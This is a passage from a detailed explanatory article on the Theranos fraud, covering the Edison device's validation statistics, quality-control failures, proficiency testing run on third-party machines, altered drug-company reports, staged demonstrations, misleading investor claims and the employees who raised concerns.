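Master concluded that Theranos "knew or should have known" from its own data that fingerstick results for potassium and bicarbonate were unfit for patients. The date by which Theranos should have known is less clear, because the company first reported on these tests in September 2013 and revised the reports in 2015, and Master did not specify which version each figure came from.

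### The syphilis test

Tyler Shultz, a biology graduate and the grandson of Theranos director George Shultz, worked on the validation of a syphilis test. According to McGinn's *Startup Ethics* (2022), the Edison detected 65% of the positive samples on the first run and 80% on the second. Theranos gave the detection rate as 95% in its validation report.

McGinn relied on John Carreyrou's book. Telecare Aware quoted the same figures from an earlier Wall Street Journal article, according to which Theranos had compiled its report from the two runs. Both accounts seem to go back to Shultz, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

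The syphilis test was on an internal Theranos list of about 60 tests in development for the Edison, but it was not one of the twelve the company ran on patients. The gap therefore probably never led to a wrong Edison diagnosis, but it is evidence of how Theranos wrote validation reports.

The better run found only 80% of the positive samples, so Theranos could not have reached 95% by reporting that run alone. It could have reached 95% by counting a sample as detected when either run found it. For example, if both runs used the same 20 positive samples, the Edison found 13 the first time and 16 the second. If the second run caught six of the seven that the first missed, the combined total would be 19 out of 20, or 95%. Theranos could also have repeated the experiment until one run reached 95%, if there were more runs than the two Shultz described.

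Dropping outliers, the results that look inconsistent with the rest, would have nearly the same effect. In the second run, the Edison missed four samples. If staff had discarded three of them as faulty measurements, the Edison would have found 16 of the remaining 17, or 94%.

Removing outliers can make a test look precise as well as sensitive. Suppose a sample has a true value of 100 and five repeats give 90, 95, 100, 105 and 160. The average is 110 and the coefficient of variation (CV) is 26%. Without the 160, the average is 97.5 and the CV is under 7%. If the total allowable error (TEa) is 30%, removing that one measurement raises sigma from 0.8 to more than 4, which changes the test's rating from unacceptable to good.

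Laboratories sometimes have a good reason to discard a measurement, such as a leaking cartridge, but the reason has to apply whatever the result was. If staff discard results for looking wrong, they remove the errors that the validation was supposed to find.

Shultz told the Wall Street Journal that Theranos routinely left outliers out of its validation reports. He and Erika Cheung, the laboratory associate, objected to the deletion of outliers from Edison results, according to KTVU's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial*. Rosendorff echoed Cheung's concerns at Holmes's trial, according to *How Elizabeth Holmes sidelined real* (2021), a repost of a news report. Cheung worked in the patient laboratory, so her account is stronger evidence about daily use than about validation. None of these accounts shows which samples, if any, Theranos removed from the syphilis study.

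According to McGinn, Shultz also noticed that Theranos sometimes claimed a coefficient of variation below 10% (a measure of how much repeated results differ) when the laboratory's data showed a higher figure. The company approved the Edison's vitamin D test for use on patients even though its results differed significantly from those of a commercial analyzer.

Master found the same kind of gap when he compared validation figures with later quality-control records. Theranos had claimed a coefficient of variation (CV) of 9% for testosterone and 12% for prolactin, but both were much higher in the patient laboratory. The CV for estradiol there was far above 20%. This pattern could result from dropping outliers from the validation data, or from research scientists handling the device more carefully than a busy laboratory could.

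Shultz later doubted that a mandatory FDA review would have stopped the fraud. He told Dark Daily that the agency examines a company's data rather than testing the device, and that the Theranos data was "largely manipulated". Laboratory specialists outside the company could not check the data either. Westgard called on Theranos to publish its method validation, arguing that data could have settled the question long before.

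### When Theranos completed the validations

In mid-July 2013, less than two months before the launch, Theranos was still changing the Edison. Daniel Young, the vice president, wrote that the company was updating the machine's electronics and the software that ran its tests. Gangakhedkar (2013), in *Test protocol for Edison devices*, proposed trying out the new version with a cartridge that covered five of the six tests due for validation. A few days earlier, Holmes (2013) had asked her for the Edison's latest results and said that it had to be validated in parallel with two other groups of tests.

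On August 31, nine days before the launch, a research scientist wrote that Theranos had not yet validated any of the planned tests for patients. Rosendorff wanted "a few more weeks", but Holmes told him that the lab could use conventional machines where necessary, according to ABC 17 News' *Former lab director who helped reporter break Theranos story says he wanted*. Under cross-examination, Rosendorff agreed that the September opening was a soft launch for friends and family.

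The federal rule requires a lab to validate each test before reporting the first patient result from it. Theranos could therefore open without a validated Edison by starting with unmodified commercial machines. The dates below help show whether it finished validating each Edison test before using that test on patients. They come mainly from the list of documents attached to Master's report, and the dates of Edison use come from the U.S. Attorney's Office.

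| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 9, 2013 | Theranos announces the Walgreens service |
| September 24–26, 2013 | First reports on six tests for modified Siemens machines |
| October 2013 | Cheung begins running patient samples on the Edison |
| January 10–15, 2014 | Edison reports on total T3, total T4 and free T4 |
| March 9, 2014 | Edison report on hCG |
| August 5 and 29, 2014 | Edison reports on vitamin B-12 and estradiol |
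| By July 2015 | Theranos stops using the Edison |
| November 2015 | Second reports on all twelve Edison tests |
| February 11, 2016 | Third report on vitamin B-12 |
| No date listed | First Edison reports on vitamin D, TSH, PSA, prolactin, SHBG and testosterone |

The dates of the Edison reports fit the prosecution's account that no Edison test was ready at the launch. They do not prove that Theranos reported results from any particular test before validating it. The earliest dated report came at least ten weeks after Cheung started running patient samples on the machine, but half of the first reports have no date. Vitamin D, TSH and PSA were all in the July 2013 plan, so scientists may have finished the reports on those tests first, and the Edison may have run only those tests that October. Theranos could have held back each of the other tests until its report was ready.

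The second set of reports came at least four months after Theranos had stopped using the Edison, during the CMS inspection. The third report on vitamin B-12 is dated one day before the company's plan of correction for CMS. The reports came too late to protect the patients whose blood the Edison had tested.

### What the scientists told Holmes

Holmes's lawyers argued on appeal that she believed in the technology because her own scientists vouched for it. *Brief of Appellant Elizabeth A. Holmes* (Cline, Downey and colleagues, 2023) cited a 2008 document that described the Edison's results as "excellent". In 2010, a senior scientist told her that the data showed the later 4-series device was "fully equivalent" to a traditional laboratory. In 2012, Young told her that the company's tests covered more than 1,000 of the codes used to bill for blood tests. The research laboratory had also validated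 hundreds of small-sample assays.

Much of this concerned the miniLab, which Theranos never used to test patients. The U.S. Attorney's Office replied that the scientist Ian Gibbons, whose 2010 work the defense relied on, was describing what the device "will be capable" of doing. The hundreds of assays validated in research may show that the chemistry worked when specialists ran it, but the federal rule requires a laboratory to establish the performance of the whole test system before it reports patients' results.

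Rosendorff's testimony was more helpful to Holmes. Cline and colleagues pointed out that the laboratory director and other scientists had validated the Edison tests before the laboratory used them. Rosendorff testified that he had never validated a test he thought inappropriate for patients, and that Holmes had never told him to report an inaccurate result. But he raised concerns while he worked at Theranos, and later said he had felt pressure to vouch for results he doubted. Still, he was a qualified director, and he had accepted tests that Master would not have allowed in his own laboratory.

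The acceptance formula may account for some of that disagreement. A report using Theranos's rule would have listed a test with a sigma of 1.1 as meeting the company's criteria. To see the problem, a reader would have had to know the standard formula and redo the calculation. Holmes, who had no scientific degree, was less likely than Rosendorff to do that. She could have sincerely believed a validation report that should not have reassured anyone, though this would not excuse her false statements to investors about which machines Theranos used.

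### Master's absence and the lost database

Master never testified at Holmes's trial. Judge Davila ordered a hearing to examine his methods, but prosecutors did not produce him there either. Five weeks before the trial, they told the defense that they might call Kingshuk Das, the former laboratory director, as an expert instead. Defense lawyers therefore never cross-examined Master on his choices, such as which of several sigma values best represented the hCG test. But his arithmetic is easy to check, and Das had separately calculated sigma values in a similar range for the same twelve tests.

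Cline and Holmes's other lawyers argued that prosecutors lacked the data for a reliable expert analysis because they had lost the chance to use the Laboratory Information System, the most complete record of Theranos's patient results and quality control. According to the defense, the government learned of the database in December 2016 but did nothing to secure it until June 2018. Theranos's outside lawyers handed over a copy shortly before the company closed. Prosecutors could not open it, partly because of encryption, and the original no longer existed by the time of the trial. Judge Davila refused Holmes's request to exclude evidence derived from the database, finding that the government had not caused the loss.

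The loss damaged the evidence on validation less than the evidence on daily use. Master worked from validation reports and from documents that Theranos had sent to CMS and Walgreens, all of which survived. Prolactin was the one test that clearly passed the standard rule. The quality-control charts showed that it had performed worse on patients' samples than in the validation, but Master could not calculate how much worse without the full data.

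## Quality checks in the patient laboratory

The Edison had to pass a quality check before it tested patients' blood, and one laboratory worker estimated that it failed about one check in four. Theranos also had to test samples sent by an outside organization several times a year. Those tests could have exposed the Edison's problem, but Theranos submitted results from other companies' machines.

### Daily checks on the Edison

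Erika Cheung, a laboratory associate, joined Theranos soon after college and ran quality control as part of her job. She loaded a sample of known concentration into a cartridge, started the machine and checked whether the result was in range. According to McGinn, a machine failed if its result was more than two standard deviations from the known value. Staff could test patients' samples on a machine that passed, and were supposed to stop using one that failed.

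Even a sound machine fails about one quality check in 20 by chance. According to Nguyen, Cheung said at Balwani's trial that the Edison failed "one out of four", five times that rate.

Cheung had no special statistical training and extrapolated from the failures she saw. The rate also varied between tests, and she put it at about 30% for prostate tests and more than 50% for thyroid tests, according to MassDevice's *Theranos whistleblower testifies to blood analyzer inaccuracies in Elizabeth Holmes fraud trial*. A more exact count would need the lost database, whose absence Balwani's lawyers stressed in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

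But other evidence supports her estimate. CMS documents put the failure rate at 29% in October 2014, six months after Cheung left (Qmed, 2016). Mark Pandori, one of the laboratory directors, testified that the Edisons failed notably more often than equipment he knew from elsewhere.

A failure rate of one in four also gives a rough idea of how much the Edison's results varied. If the results were centered on the right value, a quarter would fall outside the accepted range only if their standard deviation was about 1.7 times the one used to set that range. A test with a claimed CV of 12% would then have had a CV of about 21%. Master similarly compared the number of points beyond two standard deviations on the TSH test's quality-control charts with the number expected by chance, and concluded that the CV in use was "profoundly worse" than the validation estimate.

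### Switching to another machine

When an Edison failed a quality check, staff could switch to another one. This works if only some of the machines are faulty. Suppose a laboratory has 100 machines, and 25 are broken and always fail the check, while the other 75 work properly. Staff find the broken ones in the morning check and use the rest, so patients get good results.

Now suppose all 100 machines have the same fault, which makes each one fail a quarter of its checks at random. About 25 still fail that morning, but the other 75 passed only by luck, and about a quarter of their patients' results will be as far off as the failed checks were. Repeating the check doesn't help either, because a machine with this fault has a 94% chance of passing at least once in two attempts and a 98% chance in three.

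Cheung thought the whole system was at fault because the failures continued across many tests even when staff changed the device. Judge Davila compared her reasoning to that of an ordinary toaster user, who can reasonably suspect the design or manufacturing if several toasters of the same model keep burning bread on normal settings. Cheung could not identify the faulty part from the failures alone, but they gave her good reason to distrust a machine that had just passed a quality check.

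### Deleting readings

On one occasion an Edison failed its vitamin D check twice. Cheung asked what to do, and an employee from the research laboratory came over, deleted two data points as outliers, ran the patient's sample and sent out a result, according to McGinn. Cheung testified that this happened often, and KTVU reported that she called it "cherry-picking". She said Theranos had no definition of an outlier and nobody assigned to decide what counted as one.

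Staff can easily make a machine pass by removing outlying readings, because they know the right answer for a control sample. Suppose the true value is 100, the acceptable range is 80 to 120, and six readings come out at 95, 100, 105, 110, 170 and 180. The average is about 127, so the machine fails. Without the two highest readings, the average is 102.5, and it passes. If a patient's sample then gives the same six readings, staff don't know the true value, so they can't tell whether the two high readings or the four lower ones are wrong.

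### Ranges too wide to fail

A laboratory can also make a check easier to pass, even without intending to cheat, by widening the acceptable range. If staff set the range at two standard deviations on either side of the test's own average, an imprecise test gets a wide range and passes about as often as a precise one.

Master found an extreme case in the vitamin D records, where some of the acceptable ranges ran from zero to the upper part of the normal range for patients. The Edison could have detected no vitamin D in the control sample and still passed.

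When the coefficient of variation (CV) is 50%, two standard deviations equal the average, so the lower end of a range set at two standard deviations is zero. Master had already criticized the vitamin D test for CVs that were above 60% in some cases. Theranos told CMS that its precision was better than that, but Master still considered it inadequate after looking at the charts.

The sodium test had the same problem, although Theranos ran it on modified commercial machines rather than the Edison. In the last week of April 2015, the range for one control was so wide that a result could fall outside the federal limits for proficiency testing and still pass. Those limits date from 1992, and Master noted that specialists widely consider them too lenient. The sodium test still failed quality control twice that week. For cholesterol, also run on modified machines, daily quality control was at least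 twice as loose as the performance in the validation report.

Cheung's one in four may therefore understate the problem, since it counts only the results that missed ranges Theranos had set for itself.

### Why the Edison did worse in daily use

Several Edison tests varied more in the patient laboratory than in their validation reports. Some extra variation is expected, because a validation study may last only a few days, as the estradiol study did, while daily use brings new batches of cartridges, more machines and more operators. Machines can also drift between calibrations, and Master saw drift and bias on the Edison charts as well as scatter. Theranos had improved its total T3 test by raising the number of measurement tips from two to six, but the test still performed much worse in the patient laboratory than in validation.

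Ian Gibbons, a biochemist who helped design Theranos's tests, had earlier collected data suggesting that they were rarely as accurate in the company's machines as on the laboratory bench, according to McGinn.

Kingshuk Das, the laboratory director hired after the inspection, told Holmes in 2016 that the Edisons had apparently not worked from the beginning. She blamed the poor results on failures in laboratory control. At her trial, her lawyer Lance Wade showed Cheung a 2014 document with a process for correcting errors when a device deteriorated. Courthouse News reported that Cheung had never seen it.

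Holmes's explanation has some merit. McGinn describes the company clearing a hepatitis C test even though the chemicals had expired and the Edisons were overdue for recalibration, which was poor laboratory practice. But recalibration can only correct a machine that reads consistently too high or too low, not one whose results change unpredictably between runs, as the Edison's often did. KTVU described a spreadsheet from the trial that showed results for samples Theranos had run twice. The commercial machines typically gave an identical result the second time, while the Edisons often gave a very different one.

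Better procedures did not solve the problem while Pandori worked there, from December 2013 to May 2014. "There was never a solution to poor performance," he testified, according to Dark Daily.

### Proficiency testing on other companies' machines

In proficiency testing, a laboratory tests preserved blood plasma three times a year without knowing the samples' values. It passes if its results are close to the average for a peer group, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (2015). Federal rules require the laboratory to test these samples the same way it tests patients' samples.

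The Edison would probably have done badly. If a quarter of a test's results fall outside the limits, the test has about a 37% chance of failing a round of five samples and about a 75% chance of failing at least one round in a year. A laboratory with twelve such tests would almost certainly fail at least one of them in the first round.

Theranos ran its proficiency-testing samples on third-party machines. Pandori testified that this worried him because Theranos was running patients' samples on its own devices. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory's director at the launch, testified that management was unwilling to do proficiency testing properly. According to McGinn, Rosendorff pressed Holmes and other managers for months to introduce the legally required checks.

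In early 2014 the laboratory directors had staff split some of the proficiency samples and run one part on the Edison and the other on commercial machines. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and the prostate cancer marker. Some employees took this as a sign that the Edison was wrong, and Pandori agreed, because other laboratories had tested the commercial methods thoroughly.

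Pandori called the differences large, but he told the jury that only an expert would appreciate them because they "don't look large". Balwani's lawyers quoted this in their petition, arguing that Judge Davila should have examined the basis for Pandori's opinion before the jury heard it. The appeals court agreed that Pandori had given expert testimony but considered the error harmless.

After seeing the comparison, Balwani ordered staff to stop using the Edison for proficiency testing and to report only the outside machines' results, according to Business Insider's *Theranos only used its high-tech blood test for 'a small fraction'*. Theranos kept using the Edison for patients. Tyler Shultz, who had worked on the syphilis validation, described the practice to a New York State laboratory official without naming the company. According to McGinn, the official, who had only Shultz's description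 to go on, called it "a form of PT cheating".

### The argument that the Edison had no peers

Theranos said that the February 2014 tests were meant to check its commercial machines, and that the extra runs on the Edison were unrelated to the regulatory process. It also argued that standard proficiency samples were unsuitable for its technology, according to The Verge Today's *Theranos wall street journal criticism fda regulation loopholes* (2015). The outside bodies often modify the samples, and there was no peer group to compare the Edison with because no other laboratory used it. Theranos said it needed another way to assess the device.

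Part of this argument is sound. A modified sample can affect one method more than another, and a laboratory with a unique machine has no true peers. Theranos also tested many patients on commercial machines, which needed checking too. But the federal rule requires laboratories to treat the outside samples like patients' samples, even when there is no peer group. A passing score for vitamin D on a commercial machine did not show that the Edison measured patients' vitamin D accurately.

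At most, Theranos had a case for checking the Edison differently. Ordinary patients' blood offered an obvious way to do so, because no outside body has modified it and a laboratory can run it on two machines without a peer group. Theranos had comparisons of this kind. Cheung testified that the Edison sometimes measured up to three times as much vitamin D in patient samples as the standard machines did. Neither modified samples nor the lack of a peer group can explain that gap.

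In 2016 CMS rejected Theranos's plan for evaluating ungraded proficiency results, partly because it left out how staff would investigate a result and who had to sign the investigation.

Theranos said in a statement on the inspection that it had committed to publishing its proficiency-testing pass rate, but a pass rate from tests on commercial machines would not have measured the Edison's performance.

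### Who decided what a failure meant

The laboratory directors could see that the Edison was failing, but they could not always stop Theranos from using it. Rosendorff testified that staff sometimes ignored his directions to run certain tests on FDA-approved devices, according to ABC 17 News. Theranos also stopped showing him quality-control data while he was still responsible for the laboratory, McGinn reports. At Balwani's trial, a former director testified that he had advised against using the Edison on patients until Theranos addressed the quality-control concerns. Balwani became "upset, angry", according to Law360's *USA v. Holmes et al* (2022).

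A failed check did not always protect patients. The appeals court understood from Cheung's evidence that Theranos did not use failed devices for patient testing. But according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Das found multiple cases from 2014 and 2015 in which Theranos had reported patients' results after a device failed. Both accounts could be true if staff usually stopped using failed devices but made exceptions. Staff could also record a failed check as a pass by deleting outliers.

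Even a properly run check can miss some errors, because a machine can pass in the morning and still produce one very wrong result in the afternoon. Master found extreme outliers on the charts for free T4 and warned that routine quality control is poorly suited to catching them.

In 2016 Das's laboratory reviewed the Edison's quality-control records from 2014 and 2015 as a whole and found poor performance throughout. It concluded from them that every test Theranos had reported from the device might have affected patients. By then Theranos had held some of the records for about two years.

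## How results were presented to partners, investors and patients

By early 2014, when the laboratory directors were comparing the Edison with commercial machines, Holmes had been telling partners and investors for nearly four years that outside experts had validated Theranos's technology, and her main evidence was a set of reports that Theranos had written about itself.

### The drug-company reports

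In April 2010, while trying to win over Walgreens, Holmes emailed the chain three reports that Theranos had written but that carried the logos of Pfizer, Schering-Plough and GlaxoSmithKline. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, she called them "three independent due diligence reports on Theranos systems" and said they came from the drug companies "after their own technical validation". Holmes admitted at trial that she had added the logos herself and made the conclusions more favorable shortly before sending the reports.

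The Pfizer report described a real study. Pfizer paid Theranos $900,000 for exploratory work, according to Baron, in *Elizabeth Holmes, Theranos fraudster, claims damning evidence against her was 'false claim'*. Theranos put its devices in the homes of people with late-stage cancer and measured three blood proteins related to the growth of blood vessels in tumors. Holmes's brother Christian later emailed Pfizer a copy of the report (Christian Holmes, 2014, *Meeting at JPM*). Its data are less impressive than its conclusions. Theranos wrote that repeated results from its system varied by less than 10%, but when it tested stored samples, mostly from the study's patients, the variation (CV) for the three proteins was about 17%, 20% and 29%. For one protein, it reported almost perfect agreement with an established laboratory kit after dropping one of twelve samples, which did not fit. Theranos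 suspected that a cancer drug had interfered with the kit.

Shane Weber, a Pfizer scientist, reviewed the study in 2008. He wrote that Theranos's conclusions were "not believable based on the information provided" and that the company had answered technical questions evasively, the Mountain View Voice reported. He recommended that Pfizer put no more money into the work. When he was asked at Holmes's trial whether Pfizer had validated the technology, he said Pfizer had come to "the opposite conclusion".

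Schering-Plough scientist Constance Cullen testified that she too was dissatisfied with Theranos's report and found Holmes "cagey". In March 2010, a month before Holmes wrote to Walgreens, Holmes's colleague Carolyn Balkenhol sent her notes of a conversation with Cullen (Balkenhol, 2010, *Please call me before your Merck call*). According to the notes, someone in Cullen's group had reviewed a "draft validation" long before and thought the two companies' scientists should talk. Telecare Aware reported that Theranos misspelled Schering-Plough's name on the report for Walgreens and that nobody at Walgreens noticed.

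The evidence about GlaxoSmithKline is more favorable to Holmes. The company wrote in 2008 that the Theranos system "eliminates the need for a lab and provided quality data", as Cline and colleagues pointed out in her appeal. Nguyen wrote that representatives of the drug companies denied validating the technology or allowing Theranos to use their logos, but the prosecutors' brief cites such denials only from Pfizer and Schering-Plough. Still, a customer's praise is much weaker evidence than the independent technical report Walgreens thought it was getting.

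Dark Daily reported that Holmes told the jury Theranos had done the work in partnership with the drug companies and that she was "trying to convey that". She also said she wished she had done it differently. Her explanation might account for the logos, but not for the word "independent". A later post on her X account described the $900,000 as payment "for the validation". Pfizer paid for the study but rejected its conclusions.

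Holmes was still using the Pfizer report in 2014, when she sent it to two of the investors in her criminal case. One was Daniel Mosley, a lawyer whom Henry Kissinger had asked to look into the company. He told Kissinger that the report was "the most extensive evidence supplied regarding the reliability of the Theranos technology". Mosley invested $6 million and Kissinger $3 million. The other investor was RDV, which manages money for the family of former education secretary Betsy DeVos and put in about $100 million. Its representative, Lisa Peterson, also thought Pfizer had prepared the report.

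### The Johns Hopkins review

Walgreens hired Johns Hopkins University to evaluate Theranos as part of its due diligence before a deal. The reviewers called the technology "novel and sound" and said it could "accurately run a wide range of routine and special assays". Theranos quoted both phrases in a slide deck under the heading "Validation of Theranos", along with a statement that the reviewers had found no major weaknesses.

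Johns Hopkins's review relied on information from Theranos, and the university had not validated the device itself. Fortune (2016), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Walgreens paid the university's researchers to test the Edison in 2011 and that Theranos never delivered one. The review was therefore an expert opinion on whether Theranos's account of its technology made sense, and the reviewers had no measurements of their own to check that account against.

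Walgreens could have insisted on a proper test of Theranos's device before entering the partnership. Patients who later sued the chain alleged in the *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Walgreens' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023) that it had entered the partnership "hastily" in 2010, despite knowing of red flags. "We thought this was one of the most exciting companies we'd seen," Wade Miquelon, Walgreens' former finance chief, testified, according to Fortune's *Theranos CEO Holmes faked pharma backing to lure Walgreens deal, U.S. says* (2021).

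### How the demonstrations worked

Theranos also staged demonstrations of its devices for important visitors, using the visitors' own blood. Staff showed a guest into a room with an Edison or a miniLab and pricked the guest's finger. They started the device on a "null protocol", a program that made it run without analyzing any blood. Meanwhile, other staff took the sample to the laboratory and ran at least some of the tests on third-party machines. The guest later received a report that seemed to come from the device in the room.

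Machines in demonstrations often ran a "demo app" that kept error messages off the screen, according to Awesome Capital (2021), a blog that reposted an Ars Technica report. CBS News described an email telling laboratory staff to "hand-off" the fingerstick samples for processing in the lab. In August 2013, Jeffrey Blickman wrote to fourteen colleagues to confirm which tests they would run for a demonstration (*demo workflow*, 2013). Holmes gave Walgreens executives a demonstration that month, a few weeks before the launch. The executives believed a Theranos device was testing their blood, but a third-party machine was doing it.

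Sometimes the device did run the sample. On May 31, 2013, a woman in her fifties gave blood at a demonstration in New York. Staff tested one sample on a Theranos device there and another at the company's headquarters in Palo Alto, and the results disagreed. Daniel Edlin was preparing her report, and his emails in *Demo report coordination* (2013) show what happened next.

The New York run found no mumps antibodies, but the Palo Alto run did. The New York measles result was also low, at 42 units. Holmes wrote that the discrepancy would "be a problem" and asked whether they could correct for it. Daniel Young, the vice president, trusted the Palo Alto results because more than 90% of people her age have mumps antibodies. He suggested replacing the measles and rubella figures with the word "Positive" for both cities. Holmes agreed and asked whether there was a cutoff for a negative result. Young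 replied that the measles cutoff was about 142, though it came from a small group of people. The New York result was less than a third of that, but the report still gave it as positive.

Theranos removed the remaining test, mumps, from the infectious disease results and put the Palo Alto result at the bottom of the metabolic panel, below urea nitrogen. The finished report listed five infectious disease tests for each city, and the results all matched.

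Young also proposed changing the normal range for calcium, writing that this would not change the outcome but would make the woman's low result look closer to normal. He may well have been right about her immunity to mumps and measles, but her blood was tested twice to compare the runs, and the report left out the disagreement between them.

The investor Rupert Murdoch also gave a fingerstick sample at a demonstration. In 2015 he asked Holmes about his results because he had never received them.

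### Claims and facts

Holmes made much larger claims in meetings and investor materials. The table compares some of them with evidence from the trials, mostly as the U.S. Attorney's Office summarized it.

| Subject | What Theranos said | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the device could run | More than 1,000 billing codes | 12 tests |
| Third-party machines | Theranos did "not buy any analyzers from third parties" | They ran the vast majority of tests |
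| Military use | On the battlefield and on medevac helicopters | Never used to treat soldiers |
| Vein draws | Would fall below 10% of patients | Never below 40% |
| Revenue before 2014 | More than $200 million from the military and drug companies | About $290,000 from the military and $9.6 million from drug companies |
| Revenue in 2014 | $140 million, in a forecast made late that year | $150,000 |

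Theranos relied on other machines even more when measured by patient results than by number of tests. Holmes's lawyers said that the company produced at least 8 million patient results. The Edison results from 2014 and 2015, which it later voided, numbered between 50,000 and 60,000. Not counting its first few months of use in late 2013, the Edison produced less than 1% of the total.

The claims about military use had some basis. Daniel Young wrote in *AFRICOM training* (June 2012) that a device for the US Africa Command had passed 48 hours of continuous testing at 110 degrees Fahrenheit. It later flew on a helicopter in Africa, though not a medical one, and the command told Holmes it had "traveled well and functioned well". But Edlin testified that devices sent to a military base in the United States could not run the tests the military needed. General James Mattis, who oversaw US operations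 in the Middle East until March 2013, testified that the military had never used the device on the battlefield.

Holmes also gave investors financial projections that assumed Theranos would be in 900 Walgreens stores in 2015. By August 2014 Walgreens had cut its own goal for that year from 500 stores to 200, and a Theranos slide deck from that month, *partnership meeting* (2014), listed only 30 stores in operation. Her lawyers answered that Walgreens had talked in March about 2,500 stores within two years and had told her in September that the partnership was making "great progress". But Balwani had forwarded Holmes a statement from Walgreens that further expansion was unlikely until vein draws fell to about 10%.

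### What patients and the press heard

Theranos advertised "no big needles" on its website and said that a vein draw was "uncommon", but at least 40% of patients had one. The company's lawyers had advised Holmes that such claims needed supporting evidence, and prosecutors said she ignored this advice.

Despite the advertised accuracy, some patients received alarming false results. One woman testified that her results indicated she would miscarry, although her pregnancy was healthy. A man's results pointed to late-stage prostate cancer, which he did not have. Patients had little chance of spotting an error without a second test elsewhere. They also could not tell from the advertising which machine had run their first test.

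Favorable coverage in respected publications gave Theranos another apparently independent source to show investors. Holmes reviewed and approved a Wall Street Journal article, published around the launch, which said the company's devices automated more than 1,000 tests. In June 2014 she appeared on the cover of Fortune, after telling its reporter that Theranos bought no outside analyzers. She then sent investors both articles, which repeated her own claims.

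In October 2015, after the Journal revealed that Theranos relied on other companies' machines, Holmes said on live television that every test Theranos offered could run on its own device. Theranos had stopped using its Edison device by then. Balwani texted her that he was worried about the comment.

### Holmes's defense

Holmes's lawyers argued that she kept quiet about the modified machines because Theranos regarded its method of running tiny samples on them as a trade secret. They also said that the company disclosed the method to regulators. Secrecy was company policy well before the launch. In April 2012, Holmes asked for a document on protecting methods that Theranos would not patent (Elizabeth Holmes, 2012, *trade secret policy*).

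The trade-secret argument works for the details of the modifications, but Theranos could have protected those while telling investors that it ran most tests on commercial equipment. Many of the machines were unmodified, so they involved no secret method to protect, and Holmes denied to Fortune that Theranos bought the machines. Prosecutors also disputed how open the company was with regulators, saying that in 2013 Holmes directed officials along a route that passed only third-party machines. Holmes admitted at trial to hiding the use of third-party devices, according to Jackson in *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes admits to adding Pfizer logo to company reports*.

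Holmes's lawyers also pointed out that Theranos had publicly disclosed its use of vein draws. The company had told customers to expect some, and Holmes told a journalist in 2014 that adding more fingerstick tests would take time. This is a fair point about how Theranos collected blood, but a customer who had a vein draw still did not know which machine tested the sample.

Investors had signed statements acknowledging that the shares were "highly speculative" and that the company's projections might not come true. Those warnings covered the 2014 revenue forecast, at least if Holmes made it honestly, but not claims about the $200 million that Theranos had supposedly already earned or the machines it was already using.

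The jury rejected Holmes's claim of good faith when it convicted her of defrauding Mosley, RDV and the hedge fund PFM, though the verdicts do not show which statements it found false. Judge Davila later upheld the verdict because a reasonable jury could find that Holmes had knowingly misrepresented the company's "technology, growth, and potential". He did not think he needed to decide whether prosecutors had proved the allegations about drug companies and the military.

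Nguyen wrote for the appeals court that Holmes and Balwani had taken steps to hide the third-party machines, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were only protecting a technical method. She also wrote that drug companies had never validated the technology. However, the court did not rule separately on each of Holmes's explanations.

### Why investors did not test the device

Some investors asked hard questions. In January 2014 PFM sent Holmes and Balwani two pages of questions to make sure it understood what the technology could do. Brian Grossman, its managing partner, testified that "the answer was that there were no limitations." Holmes had shown PFM a miniLab and said Theranos was using it on patients. Grossman also had his blood tested at a Walgreens, where staff drew it from a vein. When he raised this, Holmes and Balwani assured him that a Theranos device had still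 run the test. PFM invested about $38 million.

Grossman had noticed the right problem, but he took it to the people with the most reason to mislead him. Sending a second sample to another laboratory, as any customer could after the launch, would have revealed little about the Edison, because Theranos had probably run his test on a commercial machine. A proper test required many samples and access to the device, which Theranos controlled.

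Most investors also thought that better-qualified people had already evaluated the technology. A family investment firm could reasonably expect Pfizer to judge a blood test better than its own staff could. Walgreens had looked to Johns Hopkins, and later investors could be reassured by Walgreens's involvement. But each new supporter added less evidence than it seemed to. Johns Hopkins had relied on Theranos's information, Walgreens had relied partly on the altered reports, and Kissinger had relied on Mosley, who had relied on the report with Pfizer's logo.

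Asking Pfizer about the report would have been much easier than testing the device, though the response would have depended on which employee answered. Weber had dismissed the technology in 2008, but in January 2014 another Pfizer employee, Morten Sogaard, wrote to Elizabeth and Christian Holmes that "we are still very excited about Theranos".

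## What happened to employees who reported bad results

Investors had to rely on what Theranos told them, but employees could see the data. Surekha Gangakhedkar, Adam Rosendorff, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung each told Holmes or Balwani that the company's tests were not good enough for patients. Theranos did not fire any of them, but all four resigned between September 2013 and November 2014, and the company kept testing patients.

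### Surekha Gangakhedkar

Gangakhedkar managed assay systems and reported directly to Holmes, according to My Central Oregon's *Elizabeth Holmes criminal trial dominated by allegations of deception and intimidation*. In 2013 she emailed Holmes the results of many failed tests on the Edison. Shortly before the launch she raised the problem in person, because the machines had still been failing days earlier. Gangakhedkar testified that Holmes replied that she had promised to deliver to the customers (chiefly Walgreens) and "didn't have much of a choice", according to Courthouse News.

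Gangakhedkar resigned in early September. The company's internal record of her departure gives different reasons. On September 5, four days before Theranos announced the Walgreens service, Tina Noyes, a long-serving employee, resigned with immediate effect. In *Resignation*, Ramamurthy (2013) told Holmes and Balwani that Gangakhedkar attributed Noyes's resignation to health, family life and stress, and that Gangakhedkar's own reasons for leaving were similar.

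The email doesn't contradict her testimony. Worry about the launch could have caused the stress, and people often give a polite reason for leaving. But a director who read the email to find out why two experienced employees had left would have found no warning about the Edison.

Gangakhedkar printed company documents and took them with her "to protect myself", according to BloombergQuint's *Ex-Theranos Manager Tells of Unrelenting Pressure From Holmes*. "I was afraid I would be blamed," she told the jury, Dark Daily reported. Judge Davila granted her immunity before she testified, according to KTVZ's *Elizabeth Holmes moved ahead with Walgreens rollout despite internal concerns*.

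Holmes's lawyer Lance Wade pointed out that Gangakhedkar had worked in research, not in the patient laboratory. She also said she had not known of any completed validation when she left, so she could not say how the Edison later performed on patients. But her complaint was that Theranos was launching the machine before it was ready, and another scientist's email from August 31 supports her.

### Adam Rosendorff

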